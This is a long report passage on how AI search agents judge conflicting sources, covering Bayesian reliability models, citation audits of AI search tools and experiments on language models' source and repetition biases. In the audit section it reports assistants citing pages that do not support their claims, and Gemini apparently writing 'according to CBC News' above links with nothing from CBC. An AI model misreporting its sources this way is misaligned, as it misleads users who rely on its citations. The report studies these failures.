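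probability that the claim is true = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) ÷ (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

probability that the source is reliable = *hr* ÷ (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Suppose the agent has not read any listings, so the festival has a 20% chance of being off. An unfamiliar page reports that it is off, and the agent sets both *r* and *a* at 0.5. The probability that the festival is off rises from 20% to 43%, and the probability that the page is reliable falls from 50% to 29%. Both shifts occur because the report is either a surprising truth or the sort of thing an unreliable page might contain, and seeing the report makes each of these more likely.

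The agent must count the surprise only once, so the formula for the claim uses the trust the agent had before it read the page. If the agent first cut its trust to 29% because the report was surprising, and then used that lower figure to weigh the same report, it would put the chance that the festival is off at 31% instead of 43%.

Trust in a source can recover if other sources agree with it. In the model, with a prior of 0.3 for the claim and 0.5 for each source's reliability, trust in the first source falls to 38% after it makes the claim. Trust then rises to 53% when a second independent source makes the same claim and to 61% when a third does. Madsen and colleagues found this pattern in their participants, whose trust in the first economist fell after the prediction of a crash and rose once other economists agreed, although the first had said nothing further.

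The result depends heavily on *a*, because in this model a report lowers trust only if the claim is less probable than *a*. An unreliable page about a village festival will usually repeat that the festival is on, and few people have reason to invent a cancellation. If *a* is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the page's report that the festival is off raises trust in the page from 50% to 80% and the probability that the festival is off to 84%.

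Scams are the opposite case. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. People worry about the sender if it comes from a family member, but suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance. A scam text asks for money whether or not anybody needs it, so *a* is 1, and the request can only reduce trust in the message. An agent should therefore judge a report less by how surprising it is than by how likely an unreliable source would have been to publish it. For a cancellation notice, the agent should consider whether anybody, such as the organiser of a rival event, would gain from faking it.

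The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a model in which sources can be worse than random. An agent assigns a probability to every level of reliability a source might have, from always wrong to always right. A report that fits the agent's expectations shifts these probabilities towards the reliable end, and a surprising report shifts them towards the unreliable end. If the agent's average estimate of the source's reliability is below one half, it treats the source's report of a claim as evidence that the claim is false.

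In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) gives the example of Mary, who thinks a claim is 75% likely, and John, who thinks it is 25% likely. Mary estimates that a source is right 54% of the time, and John estimates 46%. When the source asserts the claim, Mary's confidence rises to about 78% and John's falls to about 22%. After twenty rounds, they are almost certain of opposite answers.

It rarely makes sense for a searching agent to treat a bad source's claim as evidence for the opposite. A listings site may be wrong about half of its village festivals because it never updates them, but its entry for a festival is no evidence that the festival has been cancelled. It is usually safer to treat such a site's reports as random, as Bovens and Hartmann do.

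### Entrenched mistakes

A serious objection to judging sources by what they report is that it can entrench a mistake. Suppose the agent reads the six listings first and treats them as independent. It then puts the chance that the festival is off at less than 1 in 2,900. If it next reads an unfamiliar page reporting that the festival is off, the same formula with *a* at 0.5 cuts its trust in the page from 50% to less than 0.1%. If it had recognised the listings as copies, trust would have fallen only to 13%. An agent that overlooks the copying wrongly concludes that the festival is on and also distrusts the one source that was right. If it stores that low rating, it will ignore the page's next notice, even one about something else, such as a road closure.

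Mistakes can also spread between topics. *Epistemic Factionalization* (2020) simulated agents that decide whose evidence to trust based on how much they agree across several subjects. The agents split into factions with opposed beliefs on unrelated topics, even though they had no cognitive biases or motivated reasoning. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) argues that repeated Bayesian updating on testimony can have a similar effect on a single learner, who ends up finding only those views credible that support the limited evidence already accepted.

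Olsson argues that such agents may be perfectly rational, because on the classic Bayesian view an agent may start from any coherent set of beliefs. He was answering Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, who had tested his model on 285 different groups and found that every one polarised to some degree. They blamed a step missing from the model, since people who disagree with an equally careful colleague should also lose some trust in their own investigations. Olsson replied that his simulated groups polarise even when nobody investigates anything, so the missing step cannot be the cause. He argued that they polarise because agents judge reports by their expectations and allow for sources that are systematically wrong.

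This is a reasonable defence of John's logic, but a traveller who asked John about the festival would still get the wrong answer. Olsson also shows that a group's average belief in the truth can rise while the group polarises. In one of his cases the average rises from 42.5% to 50%, because John was already nearly certain of the falsehood and Mary had further to move towards the truth. A higher average does little to help someone who can consult only one of them.

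Corroboration can show that a source was right all along, as it did for the economists, but only if independent support eventually turns up. It may not for a village festival, because there is only one organiser, and anyone else who reports the cancellation probably heard about it from the town hall.

A more technical reply is that some of the damage comes from processing reports one at a time. An agent that read the unfamiliar page first and the copied listings afterwards would end with 29% trust in the page, unless it later revised that figure. If it read them in the opposite order, it would end with 13%. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain that an agent can avoid such order effects by evaluating all the reports together. But they also point out that the agent's initial trust in a source then determines the weight of every report from it,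 so a mistaken initial estimate is never corrected, however many reports arrive.

Because Bovens and Hartmann's model evaluates all reports together, it also treats a source that contradicts itself about a claim as random and disregards all its reports on that claim. A town hall that announces a festival in January and cancels it in August would lose all its credibility for correcting itself, while a listings site that never updated its entry would stay credible. An agent needs to treat the town hall's two notices as reports about plans at different times.

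Merdes and colleagues also tested whether updating trust makes beliefs more accurate. In each simulation run, an agent received ten reports from one source, whose true reliability ranged from always wrong to always right. Some agents started with trust of about two-thirds and revised it using Bovens and Hartmann's model or Olsson's, while others kept it at 0.66. Over 1,000 runs of each combination of settings, the agents differed surprisingly little in accuracy. When they had no prior information about the claim, none could recognise a consistent liar, because they started out trusting it slightly and its consistency made it more convincing.

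Olsson's model handled some of the liars better when the agents were told how often the kind of claim being reported is true. But it did worse than fixed trust when the source was highly reliable and the claim was of a kind that is nearly always true or nearly always false, because the agents' expectations were so strong that they practically ignored the reports. This is worrying because a searching agent could likewise ignore an accurate local notice that contradicts a strong expectation.

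The results suggest that an agent should be slow to lower its trust in a page just because the page disagrees with others. Merdes and colleagues contrast this kind of updating with outcome-based estimates, which compare a source's past reports with what actually happened. They note that people who use a medical test do not expect to learn how reliable it is from their own results, because extensive trials have already measured that. An unfamiliar town hall may have no record that an agent can check, but somebody could compare a few hundred notices from similar town halls with what took place, and do the same for listings sites. The agent could then use measured figures in place of the invented 0.6 and 0.005, instead of guessing them from how surprising a single notice was.

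## What have audits found about the sources AI search tools cite?

A citation audit records which pages an AI tool cites and checks whether they support its answer. Researchers have done such audits repeatedly since early 2025. An audit takes much less work than finding out how often a few hundred town halls are right, which would require many phone calls. The audited tools range from the summaries Google shows above its search results to research agents that make dozens of searches for one question. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the results may not hold for later models.

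### Which sites the tools cite

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison with the most queries. It used 55,936 queries to compare Google and Bing with six AI search engines: ChatGPT (running GPT-5 Instant), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity, Grok 3, Microsoft's Copilot Search and Google's AI Mode. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States between 16 July and 10 August 2025, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

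An AI answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while a page of conventional results linked to 10.3. Of the domains (main site addresses, such as bbc.com) in the results, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% in both kinds of result.

The 37% is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts distinct domains, so a site that one answer cited once counts as much as Wikipedia. The team also looked only at the first page of conventional results, so a site on Google's second page counted as absent. Conventional search engines also differ from each other. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google with Bing on 100 queries and found less overlap between them than between Google's search results and either of the Google AI tools tested.

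Zhang and colleagues measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of websites by traffic, where rank 1 is the most visited site. For quality, they used credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mostly reviews news outlets, and rescaled them to a range of −10 to 10.

| Engine | Median traffic rank of its sources | Mean credibility of its sources |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 2.48 |
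| Google | 746 | 2.54 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 2.95 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 3.23 |
| Bing | 2,412 | 4.38 |
| Grok | 2,507 | 3.17 |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 2.16 |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 2.79 |

The team concluded that every AI engine except ChatGPT favours less popular sites than conventional engines do. The medians support this when the comparison is with Google, but not when it is with Bing. Perplexity and AI Mode cited more popular sites than Bing returned, Grok cited sites that were about as popular, and only Gemini and Copilot cited clearly less popular ones.

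The credibility scores are hard to interpret. Bing's lead comes partly from links to bing.com, which made up 28% of the domains counted and has a score of 6.3. Gemini came last, and 41% of its citations were to Wikipedia, which can lower an engine's score because it is rated −0.9. The scores also leave out every site that Media Bias/Fact Check has not reviewed, which would include nearly all parish councils. AI and traditional search engines differed little in safety. Between 0.23% and 0.34% of the domains each AI engine cited had been flagged as malicious by at least two security companies, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing.

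The team also found, in samples of 10,000 pages, that the pages AI engines cited were somewhat easier to read than those in conventional results. It then trained a classifier to distinguish domains that only AI engines had cited from those that only conventional engines had returned. The two most useful features were that the AI engines' domains tended to have less traffic and more links to other sites. A village website has little traffic, but it usually links to few other sites. The finding about links is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a council could get more citations by adding them.

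A second study, *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller difference in popularity. It ran 4,706 English queries in September 2025 on Google and five AI systems: Google's AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o with search. Among Google's conventional results, 89% of the domains were in the million most visited, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*, emphasised the less-known sites, but most of the AI systems' domains were still in the top million.

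One version of GPT-4o, which could answer with or without searching, doesn't fit the pattern neatly. It usually cited no sources. When it did cite sites in the top million, they were typically more popular than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124 compared with 2,352.

Together, the two studies suggest that the questions may affect the results as much as the tool does. Perplexity's median rank was 1,362 in the first study and 5,647 in the second, a month or two later, and Google's went from 746 to 2,352. The first study mostly used trending topics, which famous sites cover heavily, while the second also included product reviews and computer science. Neither set of queries closely resembles local questions such as "does the ferry run on Sundays?", so neither study gives a figure for the questions where local sources matter most.

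The sources also change quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, the two runs of AI Overviews shared 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for conventional results. An AI Overview could easily cite a village page in July and drop it by September, even if the page hasn't changed.

### Fewer famous sites, fewer official ones

Grossman and colleagues used 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025 to compare Google's conventional results with AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Popularity differed most for the first source listed, which was one of the thousand most visited sites for 52.7% of queries in conventional search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Across all sources, the figures were 37.8%, 36.5% and 27.9%, so AI Overviews hardly differed from conventional search on this measure.

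Part of the explanation is that many famous sites have published an instruction for Google not to use their pages for Gemini. The team found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, and all of them had published this instruction. So had Facebook, Instagram and Tripadvisor, which Gemini never cited either. This would be a serious limitation in a case like Jurilovca, where the mayor gave his account on Facebook, because Gemini would have had to rely on somebody who repeated it.

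AI Overviews can still use pages from sites that opt out of Gemini, but they cited those sites less often than conventional search did. Opting out does not explain the whole difference, because popular sites remained less likely to appear in the AI tools' sources when the team estimated the effects of popularity and opting out separately.

Both AI tools were also less likely than conventional search to cite government and educational institutions. In a separate test, the team asked what each member of the US Congress was known for, and the AI tools cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than conventional search did. AI Overviews used more national news, while Gemini relied more on Fandom, a host of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Congress.gov may not be a primary source for what the public knows a member for, but it is one for their bills and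 votes, and on those Gemini's shift to Fandom was a move away from the evidence.

The benchmark also included 1,000 searches for services near a named city, such as a free rabies shot near Alicante in Spain. These are closer to the questions that local sources answer well, and the tools' sources overlapped even less than usual. On average, AI Overviews and conventional search had 14% of their combined sources in common, and AI Overviews and Gemini had 7%. These figures don't measure which tool cited better sources. One tool might have cited the clinic's own page while another cited a directory, or all of them might have cited different directories.

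The team's example shows that a single bad source can mislead a tool. Hours before Jake Paul's boxing match against Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview declared that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account reported a win for Paul. The date of the fight should have been enough to reject the post.

### Famous outlets in Canada

A Canadian audit seems to contradict all this. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a McGill University study, asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories on 27 and 28 February 2026 and counted the news outlets they named. Mentions were concentrated among a few well-known national outlets.

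The models named the public broadcaster CBC as the source of a claim 238 times, the Globe and Mail 93 times, the Toronto Star 10 times and the Montreal Gazette once. They also recommended outlets 6,845 times, mostly when they could not answer the question, and they recommended CBC most often. They almost never named or recommended the regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver.

But the models had web search switched off for this part of the audit. The counts therefore measure which names the models produce without searching, and these are names that appeared often in their training text. The counts also depend heavily on two companies' models. Grok produced 95% of the mentions of an outlet as a source, and Claude produced 71% of the recommendations, typically by listing the same few broadcasters and papers.

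The choice of stories also favoured national outlets. The researchers drew the stories from the social media posts of 79 national outlets and picked the two or three biggest each day, judged by how many outlets covered them and how widely people shared them. A regional paper is seldom the best source on a decision by the Bank of Canada. The audit did not test local or regional coverage, so it can't show that a model would overlook the Calgary paper when asked about Calgary.

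The Canadian result and the earlier ones are therefore compatible, since a model can recall famous names from memory and still cite obscure pages when a search engine supplies them. They could be compatible even if McGill repeated the counts with search switched on, because obscure sources aren't necessarily local. For example, a tool might answer a question about a flood in Alberta with links to CBC, a weather blog written in another country, and a site where software rewrites the news. Two of those three sources are obscure, but the answer still omits the regional paper that had a reporter at the river.

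An obscure website is not necessarily local or a primary source. The tour company that invented the Weldborough hot springs had a little-known website but knew nothing about Weldborough. Anthropic has said that early versions of its research agent tended to pick content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic. A traffic ranking would show the same change whether citations shifted from famous sites to content farms or to village council websites.

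Classifying sources by domain can also miss primary sources on popular sites. A link to the Jurilovca mayor's post would count as a citation of facebook.com, one of the most visited domains in the world. Zhang and colleagues, Kirsten and colleagues and Grossman and colleagues sorted domains mainly by traffic, subject and type. To learn whether AI search favours people close to the facts, researchers would have to examine individual pages and judge, for each claim, whether the writer was in a position to know.

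### Links to copies

Other audits check whether citations lead back to the evidence. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

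The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, then in beta. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

The test was harder on the AI tools than ordinary use. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. Google could not fail, so the 60% is not a fair measure of how much worse the AI tools were than Google. The models are also nearly two years old. But a citation is supposed to identify a source, and the tools could always have said they couldn't find it.

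Some of the failures were links to copies. Perplexity Pro cited copies on sites such as Yahoo News for three of ten Texas Tribune excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. The free version cited an unofficial copy once. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects pages for it, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy instead.

An exact copy is usually good enough for a reader who wants only the facts, unless the publisher has since corrected the original. But citing the original for one sentence and the copy for the next makes one report look like two.

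A year later, Bridgman and Owen found a milder form of the problem. In a second part of their audit, they turned on web search and asked each company's cheaper model (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published that month. When the models were asked an ordinary question about the topic, 52% of their answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, though not necessarily the one that did the reporting. Gemini's answers covered the article's distinctive findings 81% of the time but credited the outlet 6% of the time.

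These rates depend a good deal on how the user asks. When the question named the outlet and requested citations, the share of answers naming that outlet rose, ranging from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude. An agent that runs its own searches could presumably give itself the same instruction.

The researchers also tested five of the articles by hand in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The Toronto Star had reported, behind a paywall, on a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall. Claude found the facts but credited them to Toronto Life, a free magazine that is as local as the Star but was repeating its reporting. Of the two French-language articles, neither tool found the one from Radio-Canada, and they found the other only through a version published in English. Five articles are too few to give a rate, but the examples suggest that paywalls and language can both lead these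 tools to cite something other than the original report.

### What journalists thought of the answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

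The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included claims that were missing from the cited page, answers with no source, and attributions that nobody could check. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

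These figures are limited evidence about ordinary use because each question began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is Germany's international broadcaster). The assistants were therefore not choosing sources freely, and the instruction may have caused some of the errors. Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" above a list of links that contained nothing from CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini was claiming to follow the instruction without doing so. The judges also worked for the broadcasters whose material they were checking, so they were good at spotting misattributions and perhaps less forgiving of them.

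The instruction led Perplexity to make one revealing mistake when a Georgian broadcaster asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not. Unlike a festival's organiser, a Georgian channel has no particular duty to announce what happened at an event in Washington, so its silence was very weak evidence. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters added.

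### Checking each sentence against its source

Venkit, Laban and colleagues automated the checking of AI search answers. *DeepTRACE* tested public AI search engines and research agents on 27 August 2025 with 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

Their software splits an answer into separate statements and downloads the full text of every source the answer lists. A language model then judges whether each source supports each statement, and the software compares these judgments with the answer's citations. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the cited page supports the statement. For example, an answer with seven citations, four of them accurate, has a citation accuracy of 57%.

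Citation accuracy ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches for longer and writes a report. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research mode.

The last figure seems too high. Perplexity's deep research answers had about one citation for every five statements, and 58% of those citations were accurate. Accurate citations should therefore support about 12% of the statements, not 2.5%, unless most of them belonged to statements the software had classed as irrelevant. The judging model was also only moderately reliable, as its verdicts had a 0.62 correlation with those of human annotators on 100 checks. The large differences between systems are probably real, but a gap of a few points means little.

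In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC gave 130 research questions to 14 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened, so the invented addresses of early 2025 had largely gone, at least in this setup. At least 80% of pages were on topic, but cited pages supported the claim much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The check for support is called "Fact Check", which is a little misleading because it only compares the claim with the cited page and doesn't test whether the claim is true.

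The researchers also varied how many tool calls (searches and page visits) the agent could make. With a limit of 2, the cited page supported about 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, support fell to 17% and 58%, though the links still opened and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that a model with too many passages to combine starts to mix up which fact came from which page.

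This looks inconsistent with *DeepTRACE*, in which GPT-5's deep research mode cited far more accurately than its quick search. But those two products may have differed in many ways, whereas Onweller and colleagues changed only the search limit. Their scoring may also exaggerate the decline, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If longer research leads a model to write longer passages with a single link at the end, the score will fall even when the link was meant to cover only the last sentence.

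Even if the true decline is half as large, it matters for an agent that finds conflicting sources. The agent will naturally search more, which may turn up the town hall's notice but also gives it more chances to mix up which date came from the notice and which came from a travel agency.

### Supported by the worse source

Suppose that in August 2026 an agent had said the Jurilovca festival would take place on 5 September, and linked to a travel agency's offer that gave that date. The link opens, the page is about the festival, and it supports the sentence. The citation would pass all three checks that Onweller and colleagues used and count as accurate in *DeepTRACE*, even though there was no festival.

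Audits mostly measure whether the cited pages support an answer's claims, because this requires only the answer and the pages it cites. Judging whether a source was well chosen also requires comparing it with the other pages the agent could have used, to see whether its author is among those best placed to know. Venkit and colleagues state that they do not evaluate whether an answer is right.

Some of their measures could even reward a poor choice of sources. Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible accurate citations that the answer includes. If six listings sites have copied the same calendar, an answer that cites all six for the festival's date scores higher than one that cites only the calendar. Another measure counts how many of the listed sources are necessary to support the answer's statements. Five of the six listings would correctly count as redundant, but citing the original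 would score no higher than citing a single copy.

The broadcasters' journalists came closer to judging the assistants' choice of sources, although they commented on it rather than scoring it separately. Italy's Rai complained that some assistants "often select secondary articles or videos from less reliable news outlets". Ukraine's Suspilne objected that they relied on Wikipedia instead of primary sources. One Gemini answer about China's exports cited an eBay listing.

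But the journalists also criticised some primary sources. Copilot answered a question about where the 2026 World Cup would be played using only pages from FIFA, football's governing body, and Radio-Canada disliked the answer's promotional tone. FIFA chooses the venues, so it is an excellent source on where the matches are, but it is a poor one on whether the tournament is "historic", as Copilot called it. A Belgian broadcaster objected when Gemini cited the Kremlin and a Russian embassy on how long Vladimir Putin had been president. The dates were presumably right, but the pages left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. A single score for each source would not capture these distinctions, and anyone rating cited pages, as the SourceBench benchmark does, has to decide what to rate them for.

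An AI answer can also hide disagreement between sources. Kirsten and colleagues collected questions that call for a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and used a language model to label the replies. Google's first ten results all had the same label for only 16% of the questions, yet the AI systems gave a plain yes 55% of the time and a plain no 19% of the time. The 16% figure probably overstates the disagreement, because the labels came from the short extracts that Google displays, many of which don't contain a full answer. Still, someone who scans ten results might notice that two of them disagree, which they couldn't learn from one confident sentence with one accurate citation.

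The audits also leave out pages that a tool read but didn't cite. If an answer cites the travel agency instead of the town hall, the search may never have returned the town hall's page, or the model may have read it and relied on the agency's page instead. Better searching would fix only the first problem. To tell the two apart, researchers have to give a model both pages and see which one its answer follows.

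## How do language models choose when sources disagree?

Several research teams have tested whether models tend to favour information because of where it comes from. They show a model conflicting pages or competing items, keep the content the same, and change the name of the source. If the model's choice changes with the name, it has a source preference. "Preference" here describes only a pattern of choices.

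Earlier tests left out the sources' names. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that answered them differently. They showed a model one paragraph for each side, without web addresses or dates, and recorded which paragraph its answer followed. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find credible, had little effect or even made the model less likely to follow a paragraph. Relevance to the question mattered much more. The model followed a paragraph substantially more often after they added an opening line that repeated the question and stated that the text was about it.

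The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which their developers have since replaced, so the result is mostly of historical interest. But it suggests that a model could pass over a local page because of its wording, regardless of who wrote it. A town hall's notice seldom repeats the question a tourist will ask, while a page written to attract searches usually does.

### A registry against a stranger

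*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) added the names. It tested 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers invented all the facts so that no model could know an answer from its training. In one example, a model reads two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim. The tables are identical except that one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model has to say when she was born by answering A or B. The researchers made 7,440 such conflicts by changing one detail at a time for 373 fictional entities, including people, buildings and events.

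The sources were invented too. Each was a government agency, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a newspaper, a private person with a common name, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the model's answer:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, divided by the total it gives to A and B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts 55% on the 1986 date when neither table has a source, and 75% when the registry gives that date and a social media user gives the other. Its preference for the registry on this pair is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to choose the 1986 date for other reasons. The team averaged the result over all the conflicts and showed every pair in both orders, because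 many models favour a table based on its position.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private people and social media users. Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Rewording the instructions or replacing the labels A and B with numbers did not change this ranking.

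The government agencies in this ranking were often close to the facts, so preferring them doesn't necessarily show deference to officials. The team chose agencies to suit the subject. A civil registry, for example, holds dates of birth, so in this report's terms it is a local primary source for Sarah Kim's date of birth, though probably not for her eye colour, which was also in the table. The private people had no stated connection to her, so a model that trusts the registry over one of them is making a reasonable choice. The study doesn't show what a model would do if the private person were her sister.

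Two further comparisons are more relevant to obscure local pages. The team gave newspapers an invented circulation of either 100 to 5,000 or 25,000 to 600,000, and gave social media users few or many followers. All the models tended to side with the more popular source. The preference disappeared when the team relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to a large number. The team also varied whether a newspaper's name matched the subject's location. Most models slightly preferred the paper with the matching name.

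The study did not combine the two comparisons, so it doesn't establish whether a model would choose a big paper from another region over a village paper with 800 readers. The results do suggest that the village paper's small readership could count against it more than its location would count in its favor. Choosing the bigger paper would usually be a mistake when the question is the date of a village festival.

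Forcing a model to answer A or B might create a preference that would not otherwise appear, so the researchers repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This was plainly the right answer when two contradictory tables had no sources, but seven models gave it a probability of 3% or less. The highest figure was 59%, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Eleven models still ranked the sources as before. An assistant that behaved like this would be very unlikely to tell a traveller that the sources conflict and suggest phoning the town hall.

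Developers cannot reliably discover these preferences by asking the models. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favored the same source as in their choices, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant in the opposite direction.

### The same table twice

The ranking was easy to overturn. The team set one government table against information from social media users, and varied how often that information appeared and how many users supported it. The table below shows the average change in preference compared with a single user's table.

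| What appeared against the government table | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media information when it appeared in two tables, even if both tables came from the same user, but the models kept choosing the government agency's information when two users shared one table.

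An extra copy of a table moved the models about five times as far as an extra user who agreed. The evidence should count in nearly the opposite way, since a second user may add some information and a reprinted table adds none. In most cases, the models even favored a repeated table with no source over a single table that had a source.

If an agent with this weakness had found the same advert for the Jurilovca festival at two web addresses, the duplicate could have influenced its answer more than a second agency that had actually checked the information.

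Copies on the web often have different wording. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared paraphrases of one piece of evidence with distinct pieces of evidence, using up to ten documents that contradicted a model's initial answer. The results suggested that, with long inputs, models "conflate repetition with consensus". The paper likens this to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable because they have encountered it before.

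Models may respond to repetition for different reasons. In a simulated social media feed, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that Gemma-3-4B rated repeated posts higher for truth in particular, while Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every attribute. Both models were among the 13 that followed the repeated table in Schuster and colleagues' test. A model might therefore follow a repeated claim without treating it as especially well supported.

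Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources for each option, assess their credibility, and not let "simple repetition" influence the choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking. However, the models had little chance to follow the instruction, because the researchers measured the probability of an immediate A or B, which left no room for written reasoning. An agent that first listed who had said what might do better.

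Training worked better than instructions. The team took Gemma-3-4B, one of its smallest models, and kept an unchanged copy as a teacher. The teacher saw each conflict without repetition. The team trained the other copy to match the teacher's probabilities both when it saw the same tables and when it saw one of them twice:

training error = 0.2 × mismatch without repetition + 0.8 × mismatch with repetition

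The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger weight pushes the model to ignore the repetition, while the smaller one helps preserve its original preferences.

The team trained the model on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. With a reminder to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 79% when a government table conflicted with a repeated, unsourced table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the effect fell by 78%, from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

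In the last comparison, this model preferred government agencies to social media users by only 3.4 points before training, about a tenth of the effect of repeating a table. Training raised the preference to 9.1 points and also protected it from the effect of repetition.

The researchers acknowledge that software could have solved the problem in this experiment by deleting the duplicate table before the model saw it. Removing duplicates is much harder with two reworded articles, and the study doesn't establish whether the training would carry over to them.

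### Shirts, hotels and papers

A research agent also chooses what to search for and sees results that differ in many ways at once. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this more realistic situation with 12 agents, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers.

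For each request, the agent wrote a query and received up to ten live results. It could select any that met the request or search again. It saw each result's title, web address and a short extract, but could not open the page. The experiment therefore covers only how an agent chooses promising results before reading them.

A site's results might be chosen often because its items are better, so the team had a language model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the sources. Suppose someone wants a machine-washable baby-blue shirt for under $50. If a result from Amazon and one from Walmart both mention machine washing but not the colour or the price, they meet the same requirements and form a matched pair.

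Agents also tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the team showed each list repeatedly, rotating the order until every item had appeared once in every position. It then compared the paired items in the same position, checking, for example, whether the agent selected the Amazon shirt when that was third and whether it selected the Walmart shirt when that was third.

A site's raw record depends on which rivals it met, so the team used a Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating competitors from the results of their contests. Each site has a rating β, and the average site's rating is 0. Against the average site, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions *e*^β : 1 : ν*e*^(β/2), where ν reflects how common ties are. A win means that the agent selected only this site's item, and a tie means that it selected both or neither. The preference score is the chance of a win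 minus the chance of a loss:

score = (*e*^β − 1) ÷ (*e*^β + 1 + ν*e*^(β/2))

For example, if β is 0.5 and ν is 2, the site wins 31.6% of comparisons and loses 19.2%, so its score is 12.4 percentage points.

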